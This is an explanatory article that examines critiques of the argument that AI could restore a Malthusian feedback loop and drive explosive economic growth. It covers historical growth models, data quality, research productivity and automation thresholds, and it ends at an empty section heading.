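# Critiques of the Malthusian-feedback argument for AI-driven explosive growth

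## The argument from accelerating history to AI

The Malthusian-feedback argument is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence could raise economic growth far above any historical rate. It rests on the fact that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, has grown over the past ten thousand years, and that its growth rate has risen for most of that time. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the early figures are rough reconstructions. The first of these tenfold rises took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Another would bring growth to 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", at which the economy would double in under three years.

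The acceleration has since stopped. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no upward trend. Proponents of the argument explain both the long acceleration and the later steady growth with the Malthusian feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. (Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply.) Proponents say the loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that can do people's work would restore it, because companies could use higher output to build more of them.

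### People, ideas and land

The standard model of the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, begins with an economy that makes output Y from technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. Setting the land equal to one leaves

Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Because α is below one, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the worker before. Income per person, Y/p = A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises. Then comes the Malthusian part. When income per person is above a certain subsistence level, call it m, population grows; when income is below m, population shrinks. Population settles where income equals m, and solving for p gives

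p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

In such a world, better technology raises incomes only temporarily, and its lasting effect is a larger population. If land's share of output, 1−α, is one third, which Kremer regards as a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

The remaining assumption concerns ideas. Kremer supposes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Ideas are also "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A farmer who copies a better plough takes nothing from its inventor. So twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

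growth rate of A = c·p,

where c is research productivity per person, here a constant. The equation for p above implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together,

growth rate of p = c·p/(1−α).

Population growth is proportional to population, p. Since income per person stays at m, output is m times p, so output growth is proportional to output.

Kremer's population estimates show the speed-up the model is meant to explain. World population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BCE and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s the rate was about 2%.

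The rule applies to the world as a whole, or to any group of societies that exchange ideas, so it does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. In Kremer's example, Belgium is rich because Belgians can use the world's technology, almost all of it invented elsewhere.

The acceleration also does not depend on technology growing in exact proportion to population. Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so a given number of people produce a smaller and smaller proportional gain. Population growth is then proportional to p^α, or roughly population to the power two-thirds, so it still speeds up as population rises, but less sharply.

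### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means very fast, but exponential growth has a constant rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and goes on doubling every 23 years however large it becomes. The growth in Kremer's model is hyperbolic: the growth rate itself rises with the size of the thing that is growing. In general form,

growth rate of Y = a·Y^B,

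where a is a constant and B is above zero. In the strict version B equals one, as in the simple model above, and a doubling of the economy doubles its growth rate.

Any positive B leads to a strange result, which takes only a little calculus to see. If Y grows at the rate a·Y^B, then the quantity Y^(−B) falls by the same amount, a·B, every year. Something that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when Y^(−B) is zero, Y is infinite. Writing g for today's growth rate, the wait is

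1/(B·g) years.

If g is 3%, output becomes infinite after 33 years when B is 1, and after 61 years when B is 0.55. Roodman (2020) estimated the 0.55 value for gross world product since 10,000 BCE in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The table shows three economies that all start at 3% growth.

| B | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Growth reaches 30% after | Output becomes infinite after |
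|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 23 years | 23 years | never | never |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 13 years | 55 years | 61 years |
| 1 (strict version) | 17 years | 8 years | 30 years | 33 years |

In 1960, before Kremer's model, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the best-known calculation of this kind by fitting a hyperbola to estimates of past world population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates their formula for population as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with that number of years raised to the power 0.99. For 1958, with 69 years to go, the formula gives 2.7 billion people. It gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a forecast Kremer took to be a joke.

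Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, doubts that anyone working on these models expects literal infinity from the economic version either. Researchers expect the curve to stop fitting before the critical date, just as exponential growth describes an animal population well until food runs short. One reason, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical companion to the statistical paper, is that the equations treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. Ord argues mathematically that a curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. Growth can also outrun every exponential and yet stay finite on every date, for instance when the growth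 rate rises with the logarithm of size rather than with a power of it.

The argument for explosive growth requires the hyperbola to hold only until growth reaches 30%, not until output becomes infinite. Under the formula above, growth rises from 3% to 30% by the time the economy is ten times its present size if B is 1, or about 66 times if B is 0.55.

### Why the acceleration stopped

In the simple model, population adjusts immediately to whatever technology allows. Real populations can only grow so fast, so Kremer adds a version in which population responds to income at a finite speed. Early on this makes little difference, because technology improves slowly enough for population to keep up. As technological progress speeds up, population growth begins to lag and income per person gradually rises above subsistence. Eventually income passes a level beyond which further increases lower the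 number of children people have instead of raising it.

Economists have offered several explanations for that reversal, which demographers call the demographic transition. As wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, women earn more, and parents invest more in each child's education. Davidson dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880. It came later elsewhere, and according to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The break therefore dates to the late nineteenth century if one counts only the countries that were doing most of the inventing, and to the 1960s if one counts the whole world.

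Either way, the change removed one link of the loop, because more output now made people richer rather than more numerous. In Davidson's terms, labour stopped being "accumulable", the economists' word for an input whose supply rises with output. Capital (machines, buildings, computers) remained accumulable because firms can reinvest, and so did technology, because a richer society can pay for more research. But a factory owner who keeps adding machines for the same workers gains less from each one, and Davidson finds that for realistic parameter values, capital and technology alone are not enough to keep growth accelerating. Growth became steadier instead, as a growing number of researchers roughly offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

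### Machines in place of people

Roodman uses a simple example to show what happens when every input can be accumulated. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it creates a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four, because both copies can use the improved methods. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units and goes from two to six. Output rises to six times six, or 36, which is a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

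The acceleration fades if labour drops out of this feedback loop. AI could restore labour to the loop, because people can buy AI workers. A company with more revenue can order more chips and run more copies of a model the same year, whereas a country with more revenue waits two decades for more adults and may not get them. More ideas would then raise output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

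How fast the number of AI workers could grow depends on how much each one costs. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the computing cost of one human-equivalent worker at roughly $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At that price, output in their model grows by more than 30% a year if society saves at least a fifth of its income, even if technology doesn't improve. The AI workers would also improve technology, which would raise growth further.

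All this assumes that AI can substitute for people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, firms increase the ratio of the second to the first by about σ%. If every taxi needs a driver, σ between cars and drivers is close to zero, and a taxi company that doubles its fleet without hiring more drivers carries no more passengers. Once software can drive, the company can buy cars instead of hiring drivers, and σ is high.

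When σ is below one, both inputs are essential and the scarcer one limits output. Suppose a firm starts with one unit each of two equally important inputs, with σ equal to 0.5, and then adds more of only one. Its output never exceeds twice the starting level. When σ is above one, output can rise without limit even if only one input grows. σ can also describe substitution between tasks, not just between people and machines. AI may replace people completely in one task, but that task may still be a poor substitute for another.

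### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past growth was hyperbolic, and the Malthusian feedback made it so.
2. Growth stopped accelerating only because the link from output to population broke.
3. AI can replace people, both in producing goods and services and in research.
4. Returns to research fall slowly enough for a growing AI workforce to keep speeding up technology.
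5. No essential input or task that improves slowly holds total output back.

If all five hold, higher output buys more AI workers, who raise output further and faster, and growth climbs towards 30% a year.

The historical objection targets premise 1. Many economists see a few jumps in the historical record, above all the Industrial Revolution, with roughly steady growth before and after each. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tests the strict version of the hyperbola, with B equal to one, and rejects it. Roodman replied in a comment on the essay that the question is whether B is above zero. The jump view also bears on premise 2, because steady growth after a jump needs no broken link to explain it.

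Premise 3 is a forecast about both technology and what people will permit and want. Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation and customers' preference for goods and services provided by humans among the things that could keep AI out of jobs it can do.

Economists who hold that ideas are getting harder to find dispute premise 4. They point out that the number of researchers has multiplied over the past eighty years while growth in income per person has not risen. A higher rate of diminishing returns (β in the literature) means the AI workforce must grow faster to produce the same progress.

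The bottleneck objection concerns premise 5. If σ between tasks is below one, the slowest-improving essential task limits how fast total output can grow, whether that task is generating energy, running a clinical trial or finding land to build on. If only people can do that task, the objection also applies to premise 3.

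## Whether past growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps

The most careful case for the hyperbola is Roodman's model of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman starts with the hyperbolic term and adds two others:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock.

The first term is growth from reinvesting output. The constant δ covers steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten knowledge. The shocks stand for epidemics, bad weather and luck.

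Shocks have lasting effects in this model. If an epidemic delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, output would be lower for that millennium, and growth would be slower because it depends on output. Kremer's regression treated the error in each period as independent of the others. Roodman's equation carries the error forward, so any starting level of output leads to a range of possible later levels, each with its own probability. Roodman then used maximum likelihood, choosing the values of s, B, δ and the typical shock that make the recorded series most probable, with each estimate of output serving as the starting point for the next.

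Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of only 0.05, so exponential growth lies far outside the plausible range. When Roodman ran the fitted model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE, actual history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the model gives even odds that output becomes infinite by 2047. Other selections of the data move that date to between 2041 and 2060. Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026 with these 2020 estimates unchanged.

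World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts from the previous observation, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further short of the model's predictions. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman reports that a version fitted only to data up to 1700 gives the 1820 figure a p-value of about 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast. A few jumps in the growth rate would produce long runs of misses on the same side like these, whereas noise around a single curve would scatter the misses randomly on either side. Roodman accepts that the accelerations may have come in episodes.

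Roodman does not offer 2047 as a forecast either. In one simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### The population figures behind the curve

For most of the past ten thousand years, people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output are largely estimates of population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE. For dates before 1500 without an income estimate, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. His population figures come mainly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*, which Kremer also used.

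In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tentatively traces all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The later figures are not much more reliable. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones made their estimates. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE. They assign 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. Where they had no counts, they often considered a place's type of economy and how many people it could support. Their population figures therefore partly reflect their opinion of the economy, so using them to measure the economy is partly circular.

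They also adjusted the world total for the year 1, setting it 100 million below the figure for 1000 because that "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought population followed. A lower total for the year 1 makes growth before that date slower and growth after it faster, so the choice adds some acceleration to the record. But Guinnane finds that they generally assumed a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages, which would hide any acceleration within that period. Both choices make their figures a poor test of whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps.

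Other published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman, but their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. The direct evidence is much less certain. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, according to the blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*. Grantham (2022), in *The Prehistoric Origins of European Economic Integration*, thinks it likely that the classical economy at its peak was almost as large as Western Europe's during the Industrial Revolution. If so, Europe's economy grew very little on balance over more than a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with smooth acceleration there. However, a model of world growth that includes random shocks could still treat one region's decline as a shock.

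Even at face value, the older figures do not clearly show a hyperbola. Garfinkel used the population data up to 1700 to estimate the exponent B in the growth equation and got a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.5. A B of zero would mean exponential growth, and a negative B would mean that growth slows as population rises. The interval excludes Kremer's value of one, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55. But Garfinkel agreed with Roodman that whether B is above zero matters more than whether it equals one, and the interval includes zero. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because of the quality of the data.

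The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that a regression on period-by-period growth rates is too sensitive to noise, and proposed a simpler test. On the standard figures, the world grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, which is about 5.9 periods of 1,700 years, total growth would have been 5 to the power 5.9, or about 13,000-fold. Roodman's data include an estimate of 3.3 million people for 25,000 BCE, and multiplying that by 13,000 gives more than 40 billion people by the time of Augustus, which cannot be right. Growth before the year 0 must therefore have been much slower than growth after it.

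But this test depends heavily on the figure for the year 0, as Christiano conceded. If the population was actually higher then and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the 10,000 years before year 0, from 3.3 million people to a believable 330 million. An error of about a factor of two would be enough, and Christiano found that quite plausible. He provisionally accepted that whether growth sped up between the beginning of farming and 1500 cannot be determined from the data.

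Roodman checked how much errors in the early data matter. When he scaled the ancient figures up or down, by a factor of as much as 2.7 for the oldest, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is probably because B depends mostly on the rise in growth since 1700, which is large and much better documented. That makes the estimate robust, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel, who agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution and doubts only that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before.

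### Three kinds of steps

The record might show a series of steady growth rates with jumps between them rather than a hyperbola. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models world product since two million BCE as a combination of three economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A new economy begins as a tiny part of the old one and goes unnoticed until it is large enough to raise the total growth rate. The table gives the estimates from the May 2000 revision.

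| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | 2020 |

Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, in which output becomes infinite in 2004. But the comparison favours Hanson's model, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three. Christiano made the same complaint about step models in general. Extra parameters improve a model's fit even if the model is wrong, so a fair comparison has to penalise them.

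Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It then predicted 22-fold growth in world product by 2000, but the actual increase was 37-fold. The model also puts the industrial growth rate at 12% a year, about two and a half times the actual rate when Hanson was writing. Hanson attributes this gap to a long, slow transition that was still under way. If so, growth should have kept rising after 2000, so the slow growth of recent decades counts against Hanson's model as well as Roodman's.

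Roodman objects on theoretical grounds that the model, taken literally, implies that industry was already growing at 12% a year two million years ago, from an extremely small beginning. As a remedy, Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. With that addition, a larger economy still leads to faster growth, as in the Malthusian feedback, but growth speeds up at thresholds instead of continuously.

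Garfinkel favours a looser version of the step view, with one main transition around the Industrial Revolution and no particular pattern before it. In Garfinkel's reading, most prominent economic historians see the period this way. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing there, and that invention then kept growth going and spread abroad. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this put a soft limit on output per person.

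The location of the change is also hard to explain if population drove it. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians credit it with negligible technological progress in the same period. This suggests that something besides the number of potential inventors mattered a great deal, though it does not refute a model of the world as a whole. Roodman replies that economists' "technology" already includes institutions and culture, and that a larger population, divided into more societies, will try out more of those too.

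Christiano had two other objections to a sudden transition. One of them concerns the many differences Garfinkel lists between farming and industrial societies, including energy, education, transport and law. Christiano argues that unless something made all of these change together, the combined result should be gradual. Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that historians describe some of them as causing others.

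Christiano also pointed out that a model with three exponentials fits very badly with how growth has risen since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several hundred years need not look like a clean switch between two rates, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost. Population figures for most of the world also remain guesses until well after 1800. This defence is reasonable, but a transition that can take any shape over several centuries is difficult to distinguish from noisy acceleration, so the data from those centuries give little support to either view.

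The number of radiocarbon-dated finds from a period gives a rough idea of how many people lived then. The studies Garfinkel collected show separate bursts of population growth in different regions, which the researchers link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman thought this was the best part of the essay. Christiano noted that the burst comes at a different time in each region and thought that random variation around a smooth trend would look much the same. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are no help in deciding whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps.

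### Growth by addition

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) proposes a different kind of step model, in which total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of nearly 2.5% at first, but only about 1.2% once productivity had doubled.

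Philippon fitted an additive model and an exponential model to American data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict the years up to 2019. The additive forecast was close, while the exponential one was much too high. Across 23 countries since 1890, ten-year forecasts from the exponential model had errors 30% to 60% larger than those from the additive model.

The yearly gain occasionally jumps, though. Philippon uses data on British income per person before 1914 and American productivity after 1890, and finds jumps around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The gain roughly quadrupled in 1830 and more than tripled around 1930, when American industry adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale.

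Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirm the modern part of this result with a stricter test. They started with a 90% probability that American productivity grows exponentially, then updated it according to how well the exponential and additive models predicted productivity ten years ahead. Because of the jump around 1930, the data did not clearly favor either model until about the 1970s. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries after 1950. The result for China was unclear, because its productivity began to rise strongly around 1980 and sped up again after 2000.

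This is good evidence against steady exponential growth in productivity but much weaker evidence against premise 1. Jones and colleagues compare the additive model with an exponential rather than a hyperbola, and they study the productivity of countries rather than total world output. Most of their useful data also come from after the demographic transition, when proponents of the Malthusian feedback would no longer expect acceleration. Identifying the older breaks depends on using income per person as a stand-in for productivity, which Philippon calls a heroic assumption.

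The breaks give some support to the hyperbolic view. As a share of productivity at the time, the new yearly gain was 0.35% after 1650, 0.8% after 1830 and 3.3% after 1930. The breaks came 180 years apart and then 100 years apart. Three breaks are too few to establish a trend, but an accelerating process in which progress comes in bursts would produce roughly this pattern, with breaks becoming larger and closer together.

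### What the shape of the past implies for AI

Even if past growth was a series of steps, growth could still speed up again. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has already jumped twice, at the beginning of farming and in the Industrial Revolution, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, although this doesn't tell us when it would happen. Looking at the same history, Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

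Hanson also estimated what the next mode would be like if it resembled the earlier ones. Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before, counting the evolution of larger animal brains as the mode before hunting. Another change of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks, far faster than the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. Hanson thought computers that replace most human labour might cause it. But this extrapolates from three cases, and the timing is even less certain. Hanson's methods gave possible dates from 1976 to 2120, two of which had already passed by the time of the revision.

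The additive model leads to a much milder forecast. Philippon estimates the chance of a new regime at 0.5% to 1% a year, or 22% to 39% over fifty years. Even the jump of the 1930s, the largest on record, only raised productivity growth to about 3% a year. A new regime of that kind would be very good news, but growth would still be far from explosive.

The ancient data are poor, which weakens the claim that growth accelerated for ten thousand years but gives no reason to think growth will stay near 3%. If one process drove growth from the first farms to the twentieth century, its long record is evidence that restoring the missing feedback would restart it. If farming and industry each had their own causes, another jump would need one too, and proponents would have to base their case on what AI can do. Roodman's example of an economy that doubles all its inputs does not rely on figures from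 5000 BCE, but it assumes that research remains productive as technology advances.

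## Whether ideas are getting harder to find too fast

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers, and finds that in the United States it has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. If AI researchers faced the same decline, their number would have to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant, and rise much faster than that to speed it up.

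### How research productivity fell

Firms report research spending more often than the number of researchers, and spending rises partly because wages rise. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the "effective" number of researchers, which is how many the budget could hire at that wage. If a laboratory's budget and its scientists' pay both double, its research effort by this measure stays the same.

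National totals could still be misleading, because an economy with more researchers may also have more products to improve. If each product had the same number of researchers as before and improved at the same rate, research productivity would seem to fall nationally while staying constant for every product. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues also studied individual technologies, crops, diseases and firms.

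| Area | Measure of progress | Effective researchers | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in chip density | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research), 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Cotton (seeds and crop protection), 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
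| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| 469 listed firms, over three decades | Growth in sales | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold |

Chips are the clearest case. Their density grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling every two years in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 that growth took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The figure ranges from 8 to 26 times, depending on how much of the big electronics companies' research one counts as chip research.

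Research productivity has not fallen in every field. Cotton research became more productive if one includes work on pests and weeds. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then declined, and drug research recovered somewhat after 2007. But productivity fell in most of the cases, and the blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found a similar decline outside the United States.

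### How much harder each idea gets

Economists summarise these findings in an "idea production function":

growth rate of A = L^λ·A^(−β),

where A is technology and L is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is one, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth; if it is below one, some of them are discovering the same things. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. With β at zero, a given number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. With β at one (and λ at one), each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology, which is the alternative case that Kremer considered. Above one, even that amount shrinks.

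Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology, taking λ as one. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole American economy, it is 3.1. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved much faster, so each 1% improvement made the next one only about 0.2% harder.

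### Challenges to the measurement

Official statistics probably miss some technological progress, but a steady undercount would not change the result. Research effort doubled every 10 to 15 years in most of these cases, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if the true growth rate had also doubled that often without being detected.

The strongest published challenge to Bloom and colleagues, who infer ideas from growth, comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* measures ideas directly, using patents linked to census records of all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s it got about 4.8% more. Among publicly listed firms, which Bloom and colleagues studied, patents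 per dollar fell, but they rose when Fort and colleagues weighted patents by citations or counted only breakthroughs.

The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth did not weaken, as it should have if firms were patenting more only by patenting worse ideas. The productivity growth that remained after accounting for a firm's own patents did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas. They also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find.

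This is good evidence against the view that few inventions are left to find. It supports premise 4 less strongly, because the Malthusian feedback depends on research raising output, and the same research effort now raises output by less. If regulation or weak competition is responsible, adding more AI researchers won't fix this decline.

Part of the decline may come from changes in who becomes a researcher. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who find that average research productivity falls for a time as the profession draws in people less suited to it. Copies of one AI model would all be equally able, so an AI workforce could expand without this problem. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues made a rough correction for less able graduates by assuming that pay for graduates of constant ability rose one percentage point a year faster than the recorded wage. This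 lowers β for the whole economy to 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gives 2.6.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) raises a more basic problem. The calculation assumes that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, drives productivity growth. In their data, research effort rises while productivity growth stays flat, which is also what we would see if measured research had little effect on national productivity (λ close to zero). In that case, we can't estimate β from the data. We need other evidence to believe that λ is well above zero. Inventions such as the transistor and hybrid corn provide some, but not enough to estimate λ. A λ near zero wouldn't help the case for explosive growth either, because adding AI researchers would then achieve little.

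### What this does to premise 2

According to premise 2, growth stopped accelerating only because richer families stopped having more children. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the supply of researchers kept growing. In the United States it rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, or about 4.3% a year, twice as fast as world population has ever grown. If β had been zero, productivity growth would also have risen 23-fold, but it stayed flat or fell.

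The broken feedback loop can still be part of the explanation for steady growth. When ideas get harder to find (β above zero), growth in technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, productivity grows by about 1.4% a year, close to the actual figure. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers would have to grow at an ever faster rate. The Malthusian feedback might once have caused that, but nothing in the twentieth-century economy did. Premise 2 therefore needs to be amended to include both causes of steady growth, the broken loop and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether repairing the loop would be enough to make growth accelerate depends on β.

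The growth in the number of researchers over the past century also came from sources that will run out. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to rising population, and more than 80% to better education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can increase forever, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly unless something such as AI replaces them.

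### Harder ideas in Kremer's model

Kremer's simple model leaves out the rising difficulty of ideas. To include it, replace the rule for technology with the idea production function and set L equal to population, p. Food still limits population, so A is proportional to p^(1−α), where α is labour's exponent in output. Substituting this in gives

growth rate of p = constant × p^(λ − β(1−α)).

Population growth speeds up only if the exponent is positive, so λ must exceed β(1−α). Bloom and colleagues measure technology as total factor productivity, which is also what A stands for in Kremer's equation, so their β fits the formula directly. With λ at one, α at two thirds and β at 3.1, the exponent is 1 − 3.1/3, or about −0.03, and growth is no longer hyperbolic. A 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people, but it also makes the next improvement 3.1% harder, and the extra people don't quite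 make up for that.

The result is very close to the boundary between accelerating and slowing growth. The alternative β estimates of 2.5 and 2.6 give exponents of 0.17 and 0.13, so growth accelerates gently. If land's share of output is a quarter instead of a third, the exponent is about 0.22 even with β at 3.1. Matching Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the historical exponent would require a β of about 1.35, less than half the modern figure of 3.1.

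An estimate for 1930 to 2015 may also be weak evidence about the Bronze Age. If β had been 3.1 throughout history, the population growth rate would have fallen slightly as population rose. Instead it rose enormously, at least after 1700. So either ideas used to be easier to find, or something besides the number of people raised growth. The first possibility saves the Malthusian account of the past but makes the past a poor guide to AI. The second is roughly the view of historians who favour a separate cause for the Industrial Revolution.

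### When firms can build researchers

In Kremer's model, better technology raises the number of researchers only by feeding more people. With AI, it can do so in more ways. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, better chips let each dollar run more of them, and higher output pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask whether these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. They define explosive growth as growth that keeps accelerating towards infinite output, rather than as growth above 30%.

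The test is what happens after the AI workforce grows by 1%. If the resulting improvements make it possible to add more than another 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. In a simple version of the model, with λ at one, that happens when

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + 1.5·f_A/β_A > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one of four activities: software research (S), hardware research (H), research on all other technology (A), and the production of goods and services (Y).

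- **Software, f_S/β_S.** If AI does half the tasks in software research, 1% more AI workers add 0.5% to the research effort. Dividing by β gives the improvement in software that this effort can sustain.
- **Hardware, f_H/β_H.** The same reasoning applies to chips.
- **Production, f_Y.** More AI workers produce more goods, and the extra income buys more computers.
- **Other technology, 1.5·f_A/β_A.** Better technology in the rest of the economy also raises income. The factor of 1.5 arises because some of that income buys ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output again; it assumes that these earn a third of national income.

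Davidson and colleagues take β to be about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. Dividing by these values turns the left-hand side into f_S + 5·f_H + f_Y + 0.48·f_A. If AI performs the same share of tasks everywhere, the total is about 7.5 times that share, so automating roughly 13% of tasks is enough to cross the threshold. Fully automating only software research gives a total of exactly one, just reaching the threshold. Adding 5% automation in the other activities raises the total to about 1.3, and in their simulation this leads to infinite output within six years.

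Two thirds of the 7.5 comes from hardware, because hardware's β is so low. That value is based on half a century of Moore's law, and hardware may be harder to improve over the next half-century. Bloom and colleagues' alternative estimates based on productivity in chip manufacturing put β at 0.3, which would raise the threshold to about 17%. If hardware stopped improving, the threshold would be about 40%.

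The threshold also depends on what counts as automation. The formula assumes that σ between tasks is one, so automating 13% of tasks helps even though people still do the other 87%. With a lower σ, it would help less. And f is hard to observe, because a model can write most of a laboratory's code without deciding which experiments to run.

The full-automation case is less sensitive to these numbers. If AI did every task in production, f_Y alone would equal one, because doubling the machines and AI workers would double output, which would fund the next doubling. Any lasting return to research would then push the total above one, even with β at 3.1 and no improvement in software or chips. A high β would slow the acceleration without preventing it. The difficulty of finding ideas is therefore a serious obstacle when people do most of the work, but a much smaller one when firms can build the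 whole workforce, provided that land, energy and other inputs can keep up.

### Returns to AI research itself

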